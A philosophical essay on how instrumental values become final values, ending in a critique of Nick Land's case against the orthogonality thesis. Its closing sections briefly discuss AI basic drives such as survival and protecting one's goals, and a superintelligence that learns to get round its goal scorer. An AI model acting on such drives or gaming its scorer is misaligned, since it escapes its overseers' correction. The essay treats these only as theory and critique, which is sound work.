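The results for people are weaker still. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they did not. This was still the only study that had shown such an effect of extra training in people when de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) published *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. They reported five experiments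 in which longer training did not make people less responsive to a change in value. Two were attempts to repeat the snack experiment, two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and one used a task in which some rewards stopped counting.

Three days is a short time compared with a miser's thirty years, so the failures don't refute Gay or Mill, but a success wouldn't have confirmed their view either. A well-trained rat is usually thought to press out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the press and the rat not pursuing any end. Better evidence that the lever had become an end would be a rat that learned something new, such as pulling a chain, just to get at the lever.

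### Points and ice cream

Money differs from lever-pressing because it is a medium, something people collect in order to exchange it. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied how putting a medium between effort and reward affects people's choices. In one experiment, participants chose between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most preferred vanilla, and most chose the short task. In another version, the tasks earned points instead. The short task earned 60 points, which bought vanilla, and the longer one earned 100 points, which bought pistachio. Many more people now chose the longer task because it earned more points, even though it got them a flavour they liked less.

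These people put the medium ahead of the end within minutes, which is probably too fast for a new final value to form. Hsee and colleagues explain the choice by an illusion of advantage, in which 100 points look better than 60 and people don't follow the points through to the ice cream. If someone had pointed out that they would end up with pistachio, some of them would surely have changed their minds. The experiment is good evidence for the early part of Gay's story, where the mind drops the intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted points for their own sake.

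In *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) say that an activity is intrinsically motivated to the degree that a person experiences the activity and its goal as one thing. They call this "means-ends fusion". For instance, someone who walks to clear her head may stop thinking of the walk and the clear head as two things. They propose that four conditions promote fusion: the activity and the goal have often gone together, the link between them is unique, they resemble each other, and the goal arrives soon after the activity.

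Gay's account includes only the first of these conditions, and the second is hard to reconcile with Mill. An activity that serves ten goals has a weaker link to each of them, so on the fusion theory it should merge less readily with any one. Mill thought that power and fame attract us so strongly precisely because they help with nearly everything we want. The disagreement also affects Land's argument, because the basic drives are just as widely useful. If Mill is right, they are the means most likely to become ends, but if the uniqueness condition holds generally, they should be among the least likely. A defender of Mill could say that money has a single strong link, to happiness as a whole, but then the theory needs a rule for when many links count as one.

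Fusion also differs from Allport's autonomy because interest in the means may not outlast the need for the end. If the walk and the clear head have become one thing for the walker, she may lose interest in walking once she has nothing on her mind, whereas the banker still misses the sea even though he doesn't need the wages.

### Habit, error or final value

A miser might keep hoarding out of habit without valuing the hoard. Mill anticipated this objection by separating will from desire. Will begins in desire, he says, but can come under the control of habit, so that people keep doing something they no longer want to do, sometimes against their considered preference. He adds that being the result of habit is no sign that a thing is intrinsically good. Mill therefore rests his case on the miser's happiness rather than his persistence. Having the money makes the miser happy, or he thinks it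 would, and failing to get it makes him unhappy.

This is a good answer to the objection about habit, since someone who locks the door twice every night out of routine doesn't delight in the second turn of the key. It is weaker against the objection that the miser has made a mistake. The music lover beams at her ticket because she expects a concert, and she will go on beaming if the orchestra has cancelled and she hasn't heard. Her pleasure is real, but it comes from a false belief. Mill relied on careful self-observation to settle what people desire, and that wouldn't reveal her mistake.

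So it helps to remind people of the facts. A miser who had merely failed to update his estimate of his coins' value should lose interest in them once he is told, in a way he can't ignore, that they no longer buy anything. A habit may continue for a while, since people often repeat actions they agree are pointless.

Flexible planning is better evidence against habit. If the bank closes and the miser finds another bank, learns a new trade or moves to another town to increase the sum, a fixed response to familiar surroundings can't explain what he does. But he might still be planning for some further purpose. Old people who seem to love money may be afraid of illness, which a large sum does protect against. If such a man stopped caring about the hoard once he was given a generous pension and free medical care for life, that would show the hoard had been a means to safety.

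Regret works in a similar way. A man who values money as protection will be upset to lose it, but full insurance should console him. An equal payment would also console a man who loves the total, though not one who loves the particular coins, so consolation by replacement money doesn't prove that someone wanted the money for its uses.

| Why he still hoards | Reminded that the coins buy nothing | His usual way of saving is blocked | He loses the hoard |
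|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | May agree and carry on for a time | Tends to stop | Little regret once the routine fades |
| Outdated estimate | Loses interest | Finds another way until reminded | Regret that ends with the reminder |
| Fear of illness or poverty | Looks for other protection | Finds another way to be safe | Regret that secure care would relieve |
| Final value | Still wants them | Finds another way to hoard | Regret that secure care would not relieve |

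In practice, all four explanations can be true of one man at once. The test can also miss a final value, because losing something can end a pursuit even if that thing was not its purpose. Hume's rich hunter shoots partridges for sport, but he enjoys it only if he thinks of the birds as useful. He would stop if he came to think of them as useless, which might wrongly suggest that he hunts for food.

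Valuing something also involves endorsement, meaning that the person thinks the want over and stands by it. Allport quotes an alcoholic, shut up in an institution for months without a drink, whose cravings returned every three weeks and made him physically ill. Such a man might plan ingeniously to get alcohol and suffer badly without it, while wishing he had never tasted it. On Mill's account of desire, he wants the drink, or at least wants relief from its absence, but it would be odd to say that he *values* it, in the sense of thinking it worth having. The mother in Allport's example differs from him if she thinks it over and still believes that her son is worth the trouble. Planning and regret are evidence that a person pursues something as an end, but whether they value it depends partly on what they think of their desire for it.

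Even a clear case of final value leaves its origin uncertain. The banker may love the sea because it fed him for years, as Gay's theory suggests. Or he may have needed a job and, after ten years of looking at the sea, found it beautiful, in which case its usefulness only gave him the chance to notice. The mother's fear of the neighbours may likewise have kept her near the child until an affection with different roots developed. Money is the best case for Gay and Mill because it has so little to discover apart from its uses. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having two groups handle the same tokens for the same length of time, with only one group needing them to buy meals, and then making the tokens worthless to everyone. If the group that had needed them was more reluctant to throw them away, even after being reminded that they were worthless, their usefulness would have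 added something that familiarity didn't.

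## The view that people can choose final ends for reasons

Gay's money-lover and Allport's sailor never decided to love money or the sea, but people sometimes choose something in the hope that they will come to care deeply about it, as when a student picks a subject or a couple decide to have a child. Schmidtz thinks people can make such choices for good reasons, and that ordinary reasoning about means can supply those reasons. This seems to conflict with the ticket argument, according to which reasoning about means never gives a ticket any value apart from the concert. Schmidtz avoids the conflict by distinguishing the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it.

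### Kate's career

Besides final and instrumental ends, Schmidtz recognises *constitutive* ends. If someone runs two miles to get exercise, her run is a constitutive end, because running is itself exercise. We can justify instrumental and constitutive ends by pointing to the further ends they serve, but we can't justify pursuing a final end this way, because we pursue it for its own sake.

Schmidtz adds a fourth kind, the *maieutic* end, named after midwifery, to which people compare Socrates' teaching. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. For example, Kate is a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She achieves her end of finding a career by settling on medicine, then trains as a surgeon and comes to value the work for itself.

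Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing medicine can differ from her reason for pursuing it, so it does not follow that medicine is only a means to having a career. He uses his own writing as an example. A love of writing may have helped him get a university job, and he may even have known that it would when he began to cultivate it. But he could still love writing for itself, and he might well go on writing after he retires. Schmidtz points out that the claim that people always pursue an end for the reason they first chose it would be a claim about human psychology, which evidence could refute.

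Kate's wish to find a career doesn't have to last, unlike her wish for prestige in the earlier version of the story. Once she has settled on a career, she no longer needs to look for one, but this gives her no reason to give up surgery. She can still value having a career. Schmidtz compares this to his parked car, which he values but would need to pursue only if the brake failed and it rolled down the hill.

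In the terms of the ticket example, Kate's wish for a career gave her a reason to acquire an *r* for medicine, a value that medicine would have for her apart from its uses. She could not produce that *r* by calculating about careers, and it had to develop as she trained and worked. The realistic agents described earlier would mostly refuse such a change, because a new end would compete with their existing ones. Kate has a reason to accept it because one of her existing ends is to acquire a new one.

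Schmidtz also imagines that Kate's husband dies in a car crash. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she should now drop the devotion and look for somebody else. She can't, because any of several men might once have met that need, but now she misses him in particular. Grief of this kind is common, and it is good evidence that people can come to value for itself something they first chose to fill a need.

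### A chain with no loose ends

Kate's wish for a career also needs a justification. Schmidtz treats it as part of a wider maieutic end, finding things to live for, and offers three models of what might support that wider end. In the first, we simply have the wider end, and nothing supports it. In the second, things to live for strengthen our will to survive, and survival is the end we simply have.

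The third model also includes a reason to survive. Schmidtz thinks the bare wish to survive will weaken in someone who has nothing to survive for. Kate studies anatomy to become a surgeon. She chose surgery to have a career, wanted a career to have something to live for, and needed something to live for to keep up her will to survive. Once she has chosen surgery, she needs to survive in order to practise it, so her reasons form a loop.

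Kate's circle is better than that of the man who works only to eat and eats only to work, because it contains things she pursues for themselves. She also had a way to enter it, because she instinctively wanted to survive before she had any reason to. Schmidtz compares this instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than a foundation, which has to stay in place. He adds that a wish for happiness or a dislike of boredom could also be the starting point.

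Survival is one of Omohundro's basic drives. In this model, Kate starts with survival as a final end, it leads her to acquire other final ends, and it then becomes a means to them. So a person might acquire all her later ends because of a basic drive and still not hold them for the sake of that drive.

However, the circle justifies less than "no loose ends" suggests, because a man who lives for a feud could complete it too. The feud gives him something to live for, which strengthens his will to survive, and he needs to survive to carry on the feud. Schmidtz claims only that choosing a final end can be rational, not that the end itself is.

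He does suggest ways of comparing them. A drug habit is a poor choice because it weakens a person's ability to pursue anything else, and because others can no longer depend on him. Kate might enjoy the jazz guitar, but she wouldn't gain a sense of competence from it if all her friends found her playing intolerable. An end can be too easy, as building model ships would be if it took only a moment, or overwhelmingly large. Someone may find more to live for in coaching children's football than in trying to end world hunger. Even a perfectly satisfied chess champion may have chosen badly if chess has left him unable to care about anything else.

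If none of this settles the matter, Kate can still reasonably pick something and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car eventually has to buy one. These comparisons might persuade the man with the feud that he could have had a fuller life, but they don't give him a reason to think revenge is wrong.

### Why it helps to have final ends

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) describes a familiar way of distinguishing means from ends, on which a means gets its value from a desirable end outside it. The essay dates from 1992, and Schmidtz draws on it. In the lecture *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) argues that value also passes from means to ends.

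Suppose a man wants to restore an old boat. On the familiar view, sanding the hull is valuable because it helps to produce a restored boat. Frankfurt would add that the man also benefits from *having* the aim, because it gives him something useful to do. If he had no final ends, nothing he did could be useful. His final end is therefore also a means, because it makes worthwhile activity possible. And since people want to be doing something useful, he can value the sanding for itself, though only because it helps restore the boat. Frankfurt calls this "intrinsic" value, which here is called final value.

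Frankfurt thinks we need worthwhile activity because without it we would be terribly bored. As boredom deepens, we notice less and tell fewer things apart, until we tend to fall asleep. He concludes that avoiding boredom is a form of self-preservation, one that keeps the self active and not just the body alive. This is speculative, and people can dislike boredom even if it doesn't threaten their existence, but the rest of his argument assumes only that we want something worth doing.

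If the man needs his boat to have something to do, perhaps the boat is only a means after all. *The Paradox of the End* comes close to this view, holding that an end is valuable because it gives direction to our efforts. It follows that we should both try and not try to achieve our ends, since success would take away the striving that made life meaningful.

Frankfurt considers a man who tells a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she won't conclude that he is using her, because he gets the benefit of loving her only if he cares about her good for its own sake. This is a good reply for love, since loving someone isn't a task to be finished. It works less well for the man with the boat, whose task ends when he launches it and who may then have nothing to do on Saturdays.

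Frankfurt disagrees with Schmidtz about how we come to have particular final ends. Final ends are useful, which gives us a reason to have some but doesn't determine which ones. According to Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, particular final ends come from love, and we don't come to love things by reasoning. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't usually come from noticing some exceptional value in the children. In the earlier lecture, Frankfurt calls the hope that reason might require us to adopt certain final ends a "will-o'-the-wisp".

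He also thinks that someone who set aside everything he cared about to ask neutrally what he should care about would have no way to begin. Schmidtz agrees that we need some unchosen ends to start with, but adds that we may later leave them behind, as we outgrow childhood.

### Changing an end by thinking about it

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that ends change while we work out how to reach them, whereas Schmidtz and Frankfurt mostly write as if a person either has an end or doesn't. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey uses Charles Lamb's story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought the story was absurd because we can't sensibly judge an end apart from what it takes to get it. He held that means and ends form a continuum, since whatever we achieve becomes a condition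 of what we do next. On this view, we can also assess any end as a means, so no end is final in the sense of being exempt from that assessment.

Dewey also rejected the idea that people start with a fixed list of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that his account begins with impulses. Children, for example, move constantly even when they have no purpose. An impulse can be directed towards many different ends, whereas a desire is defined by what would satisfy it.

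A Humean can explain the roast pork without a continuum. If the pork is worth 10 to someone and the house is worth 1,000, burning the house to roast the pork is a bad trade, but the pork is still worth 10. Dewey makes a better case with education. In the chapter *Educational Values* of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argues that pupils should at some time enjoy each subject for its own sake, arithmetic as much as poetry, because otherwise it will be less useful to them as a means. A pupil who has enjoyed playing with numbers may later notice uses for them that a bored pupil would miss. This is an instrumental reason for coming to value arithmetic as an end, much like Schmidtz's reason for learning to love writing.

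Despite the continuum, some means are not part of the end. Few people value the dentist's drilling as part of having healthy teeth, and most would gladly skip it if they could have healthy teeth without it.

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) describes another way thinking can change an end. We often start with a vague end and make it more specific. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, adapts one of his examples. A diner wants something light and vegetarian. The only such dish on the menu is a salad, and she realises she would really like it. She has reasoned her way to wanting the salad, but she wants it for its own sake, not in order to eat something light.

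Sylvan gives a similar account of someone who decides to knock because he wants to respect a housemate's privacy. On that occasion, respecting her privacy consists in knocking, and he needn't think of knocking as a way to bring about anything else.

For Richardson, a specific end must still be a case of the general one, so a steak wouldn't qualify. If several specific ends qualify, we should ask which fits best with our other ends, and we may revise some of those as well. Reason can therefore do more than Hume allowed, because it can change what a person wants for its own sake without calculating causes and effects. But the diner is making an existing end more specific, not turning a means into an end.

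### The widower's pigeons

The lonely widower mentioned earlier took up keeping pigeons because he wanted something to care about. Suppose he buys six birds, and a year later he loves them. Schmidtz, Frankfurt and Richardson would each explain differently how he came to love them.

On Schmidtz's view, a man might start with the maieutic end of finding something to care about. He considers a choir and an allotment, but chooses pigeons because he is good with birds and they will depend on him every morning. This reasoning about means justifies his choice. Once he cares about the pigeons, he has achieved the end he started with, and he feeds them for their own sake.

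Frankfurt would say that buying the birds gave the widower a chance to grow to love them, but that no conclusion he reached made him love them. He might have spent the same year with them and felt nothing. They are precious to him because he loves them, even if a pigeon expert would think them very ordinary. Having them is also useful because it gives him a reason to get up at six, and he may come to value scraping the loft floor because it helps the birds.

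On Richardson's account, we might describe the pigeon keeper as starting with a vague wish to look after something living. Keeping pigeons is his way of making that wish specific. He would also ask whether keeping them fits with his other ends, such as being free to visit his sister.

These descriptions are compatible, but they differ over what happens if the widower's daughter moves in next door with three small children. He now has plenty to care about and wouldn't buy pigeons if he were choosing today. On Schmidtz's account, he still has the same reason to feed them, because his reason is now the pigeons themselves. On Frankfurt's account, his reason depends on whether he still loves them, and he can't choose whether he does. On Richardson's account, the children give him a new way of looking after something living, so he may need to reconsider how the birds fit into his life, and he could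 reasonably give some away.

Suppose instead that the pigeons would be healthier with a neighbour who has a bigger loft. If the widower keeps them only to fill his mornings, this gives him no reason to part with them. But if he loves them, he has a strong reason to give them to the neighbour, because love, as Frankfurt defines it, is concern for the good of what one loves, for its own sake.

### Playing to win

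Unlike the widower, who took a year to love his pigeons, the board game players described by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen can take up an end as soon as they have read the rules. Some players value winning for its own sake or for a prize. Others, whom he calls "striving players", try to win because they want the struggle. They can't get absorbed in the game unless they care about winning while they play, so they temporarily treat winning much like a final end.

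In support of this, Nguyen imagines a player who tries hard to win games against his wife but won't secretly read a strategy guide that would let him win every time. If he wanted victories above all, he would read it. He doesn't because easy victories would spoil the struggle, yet during the game he sincerely wants to win. Nguyen calls such ends "disposable", because the player can drop them afterwards without much effect on the values he lives by.

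Camp points out that disposable ends are not especially unusual, since people often take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. Nguyen thinks games are more distinctive, partly because players often have to turn their attention away from their further purpose.

Another critic, Elijah Millgram, objects that games mostly come with a set goal. *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* notes that the goal in chess is to checkmate the opponent's king. In real life, as Nguyen reports the objection, we have to decide on our ends ourselves. This limits what games can show about Kate. They are good evidence that people can adopt an end for a reason and then pursue it wholeheartedly, but Kate also has to work out which end to adopt, without rules that specify it.

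Games also don't refute Frankfurt's claim that we can't choose what we love. Frankfurt thinks that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, at least until we have reached the goal. A striving player may care about winning in this sense, since he would be annoyed to lose interest halfway through. But he would usually be just as happy with a different game, while someone who loves a person won't accept a substitute.

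### The toxin puzzle

Kate chose medicine because having a career would be good for her. But this benefit doesn't seem to be a reason to think surgery is valuable. Philosophers would call it a reason of the wrong kind. If someone threatens to shoot you unless you admire him, you have a good reason to *want* to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him any more admirable.

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Gregory Kavka raised a similar problem about intentions. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account by morning. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis or arranging a penalty for failing to drink.

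Suppose you value the money at 1,000 and the illness at −10. By tomorrow afternoon, you will either have the money or not. If you have it, drinking leaves you with 990 and not drinking leaves you with 1,000. If you don't have it, drinking leaves you with −10 and not drinking with 0. Either way, you will be better off not drinking. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concludes that to intend to do something, we need a reason to do it, and that the usefulness of the intention isn't enough.

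If valuing works the same way, Kate can't value surgery just because valuing it would be useful. Schmidtz can accept this, because he thinks people come to love a person or a career step by step, not by a simple act of will. Kate can enrol at medical school, learn anatomy and spend time with surgeons who love their work, and she has good reasons to do each of these things before she values surgery for itself. Frankfurt likewise allows that people can sometimes arrange their lives to make love more likely. Kavka's deadline and his ban on tricks rule out this kind of gradual change. If the billionaire instead paid people to love some bitter drink five years from now, quite a few would probably earn the money.

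The timing of the benefits also differs. In Kavka's case, you get the money before you drink, so drinking would bring you nothing but illness. Kate gets most of the benefit of caring about surgery while she practises it, and she would lose much of that benefit if she stopped caring. She therefore never reaches a point where she has the whole benefit and only the drawbacks remain.

These replies show how Kate can acquire the end, but the benefits of having it are still not reasons for valuing surgery. If she had to remind herself before every operation that surgery gives her something to live for, we would doubt that she valued it for itself. Her reasoning about means justified her choice of medicine, and years of practice then gave her the new final value. Any reason she has to think that surgery is worth valuing must come from surgery itself, perhaps from what it does for her patients.

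### Learning to value something

Kate can understand at sixteen why a career would be good. It is harder to see how she could understand what makes surgery worth doing for its own sake. If she fully understands this, she seems to have the value already, and if she doesn't, it is unclear how what makes surgery worthwhile could give her a reason to train.

Agnes Callard tries to solve this problem in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class. The student doesn't yet love classical music, but she suspects it contains something worth hearing that she can't hear yet. She may promise herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony, but if chocolate and a good mark were all she got from the class, she would think something had gone wrong.

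Callard says that such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she has only begun to grasp. The student knows that she understands her reason poorly now and expects to understand it better later. A classmate who takes the course for an easy mark could explain his reason completely on the first day and has no reason to keep listening once he has the mark.

A maieutic end, such as a general wish for something to live for, doesn't give the student a reason to choose music rather than stamps, but a faint sense that the music is good does. Schmidtz comes close to this idea when he describes a student unsure what to study who chooses philosophy partly because she expects to come to see it as good in itself. For Callard, though, the student is trying to *learn* to value something, and the usefulness of having a new value is not her main reason.

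A vague sense of value can mislead people. A recruit to a cult may also feel that its teachings contain something important that she can't see yet, and the leaders may tell her that any doubts show how much she still has to learn. So aspirants need to check their progress. The music student can ask whether she now hears things in a piece that she missed a month ago, and whether people with no reason to flatter her hear them too. If she still hears nothing more in the music after several years, she has good reason to stop.

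If Callard is right, the music student's love of music didn't grow out of an instrumental value. The chocolate helped by keeping her listening, as wages kept Allport's sailor near the sea. A sceptic could reply that she simply got used to the music and called the change learning. This reply would be more convincing if she came to love whatever she heard often enough, and less so if she could explain why she loved one symphony but still found another dull after hearing both equally often.

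## Land's claim that every natural purpose began as a means

The widower who grew to love his pigeons and the student who grew to love symphonies seem to have gained new ends. Land thinks that any new final value they have is an old instrumental value that has grown beyond its original function, and that the only real purposes behind it are survival, resources and the other basic drives. He argued for this in "Against Orthogonality", part of a longer dispute about what capitalism is for.

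### A quarrel about tools

The quarrel took place within neoreaction, a small online movement of the anti-democratic right. Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the economy "should (and must be) subordinated to something beyond itself". *Of Machines and Monkeys* explains his reasoning. Just as we eat in order to live, an economy produces things so that people can escape hunger and pursue what matters more. On this view, a society that treats the growth of resources as its ultimate purpose mistakes a means for an end.

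Jessica Taylor (jessicata) summarises Land's reply to Anissimov, a 2013 post called "Monkey Business", in her *Book review* (2024) of Land's collected posts. Land agreed with Anissimov about what was happening but didn't think it was a mistake. In modern societies, he says, tools that people took up for other purposes come to "dominate the social process", until accumulating resources becomes an aim that governs the rest. He calls this means-ends reversal, and resistance to it "advocacy for the perpetuation of stupidity". The "monkey business" of the title is the competition for sex and status that people inherited from their ape ancestors.

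Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, attributes the reversal to competition, which forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production. But this can change where the money goes without changing what anybody values. Suppose a baker opens a shop to feed her family. A rival buys a faster oven and cuts his prices, so she has to buy one too, and then he buys a bigger one. After twenty years, nearly all the profit in the town's bread trade goes on ovens, and someone who saw only the accounts might conclude that the trade exists to improve ovens. Yet both bakers may still want only to feed their families, and may wish the race would stop.

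In "Against Orthogonality", Land extends the dispute from capital to intelligence. Bostrom had described intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes along which possible artificial minds can vary freely. Land thinks this repeats Anissimov's mistake, because it treats intelligence as a tool for purposes that come from somewhere else.

### The argument step by step

The central passage, which Pollack reproduces, is three sentences long and begins with its conclusion, that the basic drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". If we put the reasoning in order and add a premise that Land leaves out, it seems to go like this:

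1. Almost any final goal requires an agent to seek survival, efficiency, resources and so on. People who accept the orthogonality thesis admit this.
2. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." This is the origin claim.
3. Nobody has any prospect of finding purposes outside nature, and the search is incompatible with scientific integrity.
4. So every final value that anyone has is an enlarged instrumental value.
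5. An enlarged instrumental value has no purpose of its own beyond the basic drives. (Land doesn't state this premise.)
6. So the basic drives are the only real purposes. This is the exhaustion claim.

The word "hypertrophy" makes the gap easier to miss. It is the medical term for the enlargement of an organ or muscle, and since an overgrown muscle is still a muscle, it suggests that an overgrown means is still a means. Allport's comparison to a tree, which no longer feeds on the seed it grew from, suggests the opposite, but neither comparison is evidence.

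Land expects people to protest that humanity is doomed if machines have only the basic drives. He rightly answers that this doesn't make the claim false.

Pollack finds the origin claim plausible but calls the rejection of purposes outside nature a statement of faith, and his own alternative is God. Even if Land is right to reject such purposes, this supports his case against orthogonality less than he thinks. Land describes orthogonality as the view that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", which could mean that values come from beyond nature or only that intelligence doesn't produce them. Bostrom needs only the second, weaker claim. Suppose a tired programmer mistypes a line of code, and a machine ends up with the final goal of counting grains of sand. That goal has a natural origin, but the machine's intelligence didn't produce it. A thorough naturalist can therefore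 accept the orthogonality thesis, though Land's refusal to look outside nature does count against traditionalists who want a divine purpose above the economy.

### Useful to genes or useful to a person

The origin claim says "never", so a single counterexample would refute it. Whether there is one depends on what "instrumental" means.

If an instrumental value is a means for the agent who has it, the claim is false. By the regress argument, an agent's first final values can't have begun as means. A newborn wants milk and warmth without having wanted anything else first. Later final values needn't begin as means either, as Gay's example of the inherited political party shows.

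Land's claim is much more plausible if "instrumental" means useful for selection, which is how Pollack reads it. The claim would still need exceptions for traits that spread by luck or as side effects of something useful, but Land could add those without changing much.

However, this reading loses the connection to the basic drives, which are things an agent needs for its *own* goals. The table shows how much the two kinds of usefulness can differ.

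| Value | Useful for selection? | Ever a means for the person? | Only a means now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious saver's interest in coins | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| The old miser's love of coins | Probably not | Yes | No |
| A child's taste for sugar | Yes, for her ancestors | No | No |
| A mother's love for her baby | Yes | Usually not | No |

The exhaustion claim would be true only if every row ended in "yes." Land makes every row seem to end that way by counting anything useful for selection as instrumental and then treating anything instrumental as one of the agent's means.

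### From origins to exhaustion

Suppose every final value began as a means for the person who has it. Two men start sharing a car to work because it saves petrol. Twenty years later, both have retired and neither drives, but they still meet every Thursday. A girl takes up the violin to please her father and goes on playing for forty years after his death. The original motives explain how these activities began, but not what the men or the violinist want from them now.

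Friends often help each other to survive, but that would not let Land explain every act of friendship as secretly serving the basic drives. Suppose one of the men spends his savings on nursing the other through a long illness, and ends up poorer, more tired and without his friend. He has lost resources, not acquired them. Land could reply that a disposition to loyalty is generally useful over many generations, but that is again usefulness for selection, which was never the man's aim.

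Lê offers a premise that would close the gap. He takes from Nietzsche the idea that power, which people regard as a means to ends they choose, is "actually just our fundamental end all along". He adds that Bostrom and Omohundro come close to this when they say that any agent will seek certain things whatever its goal, but they don't conclude that such a means is the fundamental end. Land told Lê that he agreed with a huge amount of this.

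If power was the end all along, though, then no means ever became an end, and the origin claim is wrong. The premise is also poorly supported. Every goal takes some power to achieve, but that doesn't make power the goal, just as heat isn't a cook's goal merely because every hot meal requires it.

A world that contained only basic drives would also be strange. Land introduces these drives as sub-goals that almost any terminal goal requires. *Anthropol*, an anonymous summary of lectures Land gave in 2015, includes among them the drive to protect one's final goal from change, which would have nothing to protect if there were only basic drives. The others could perhaps serve one another, with an agent surviving in order to gather resources and gathering resources in order to survive, but that would be as empty as working only to eat and eating only to work. To escape this circle, Land has to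 make at least one of the drives an end in itself. He chooses intelligence, and that choice needs its own argument.

Some of Land's other remarks also fit badly with the exhaustion claim. In the interview with Lê, he complains that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs. They spend its output on social projects, many of them counterproductive in his view, instead of feeding it back into production. He thinks that anyone who is confident that the reversal of means and ends must prevail, because it is the only thing that makes sense, is "in some sense deluded". So on Land's own account, people are pursuing other purposes on an enormous scale and with some success. He may think these purposes are stupid, but it is hard to see in what sense they aren't real.

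Perhaps by "real" Land means "able to last". On that reading, values that don't serve the basic drives will lose out to values that do. Whether competition works like that is a factual question about selection and training. Even if it does, a value that will die out can still be what someone lives for, as a love of the violin is for a violinist even if no one inherits it.

A thought experiment in Taylor's review helps to explain why the exhaustion claim can look true from outside. She compares a machine that wants only paperclips with one that wants what human beings would want on reflection. She thinks both would convert most of the Earth into computing hardware, harvest the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. Their behavior might not start to differ for millions of years, when one would build paperclips and the other something more like a human utopia. An observer of the early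 period would see only basic drives, even though the two machines would have had different final values throughout.

### Whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal

Land tries to show in two other posts, "Stupid Monsters" and "More Thought", that intelligence can't remain only a means. He thinks a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips, couldn't exist. He argues that an advanced intelligence must be able to work on itself, so that its thinking is "(irreducibly) an action upon itself", and that a mind that can rebuild its own thinking would examine its goals as well as its methods. In "More Thought" he connects this with the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. He argues that a slave isn't a full intelligence and that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself".

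Land is right that a machine needs some motive to think, but it doesn't follow that it must value thinking for its own sake. A law student who works hard only to please her parents still learns the law, and Omohundro's chess robot has an excellent reason to improve its mind because it would then play better chess.

*Anthropol* records a more interesting complaint, that the standard story joins an explosive drive towards self-improvement to an unrelated goal, since making paperclips does nothing to make a machine more intelligent. The combination is peculiar, but that doesn't make it impossible. Many human lives are peculiar in the same way, such as that of a brilliant engineer with a passion for model trains.

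Land also has some evidence. Evolution shaped human brains to spread genes, but people invented contraception. He adds that Moses had no lasting success in binding people to his commandments. Until a few million years ago there were no large brains with much independence, which Land takes as a sign that evolution could hardly produce a powerful mind and keep it under control. A more ordinary explanation is that large brains use a lot of energy, and most animals wouldn't benefit enough from one to make up for it.

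Contraception is better evidence, and Taylor notes that Yudkowsky uses the same failure of evolution to argue that we will find it hard to give machines the goals we intend. Contraception shows that a capable mind can stop doing what its design was useful for. But people who use it have mostly kept the desire for sex and avoided the reproduction that spread their genes. They didn't replace that desire with one for intelligence. If anything, the example counts against the exhaustion claim, because it shows that ends can persist after they stop serving the function that made them useful.

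Taylor isn't persuaded that Land has ruled out the paperclip maximiser, though she thinks a stable one would be hard to build. A system that searches for clever solutions may create parts with aims of their own, which then take control. One can imagine a machine in which a simple, fixed component scores possible futures while the rest keeps getting cleverer, until it learns to get round the scorer, much as people use sweeteners to get sweetness without the calories. The machine might then stop pursuing paperclips, but that gives no particular reason to expect that the aim which takes over will be intelligence.

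### Gandhi and the intelligence pill

Taylor thinks Land's best essay against orthogonality is probably "Will-to-Think", which doesn't depend on the origin claim. It starts from the story of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land finds this story unhelpful and replaces the pill with one that would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence. This pill might also change what he wants, even radically, and he can't foresee how, because only someone who has taken it can think the change through.

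Land asks whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He says any answer except "no" is "self-destructively contradictory, and actually (historically) unsustainable". The contradiction seems to be that if Gandhi refuses the pill for a reason, he must have relied on his intelligence to find that reason and judge it a good one. But if he trusts the intelligence he has, it seems perverse to distrust a better one. Land adds that by agreeing to think about the question, we have already decided it.

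This is partly right. A doctor has no good defence for refusing to read the results of a drug trial in case they change her mind about the drug. Gandhi would also not object to a pill that only made him better at arithmetic and strategy. But the pill he is offered may also change his ends, and he can trust his reasoning about what it might do without trusting the desires he would have after taking it.

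Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that, by his present values, Gandhi's work is worth 10. If he takes the pill and his values survive, he will be so much more effective that his work will be worth 50. If the pill turns him into a very clever lover of violence, the result will be −200. Where *p* is the chance of this happening, he should take the pill only if

50(1 − *p*) − 200*p* > 10,

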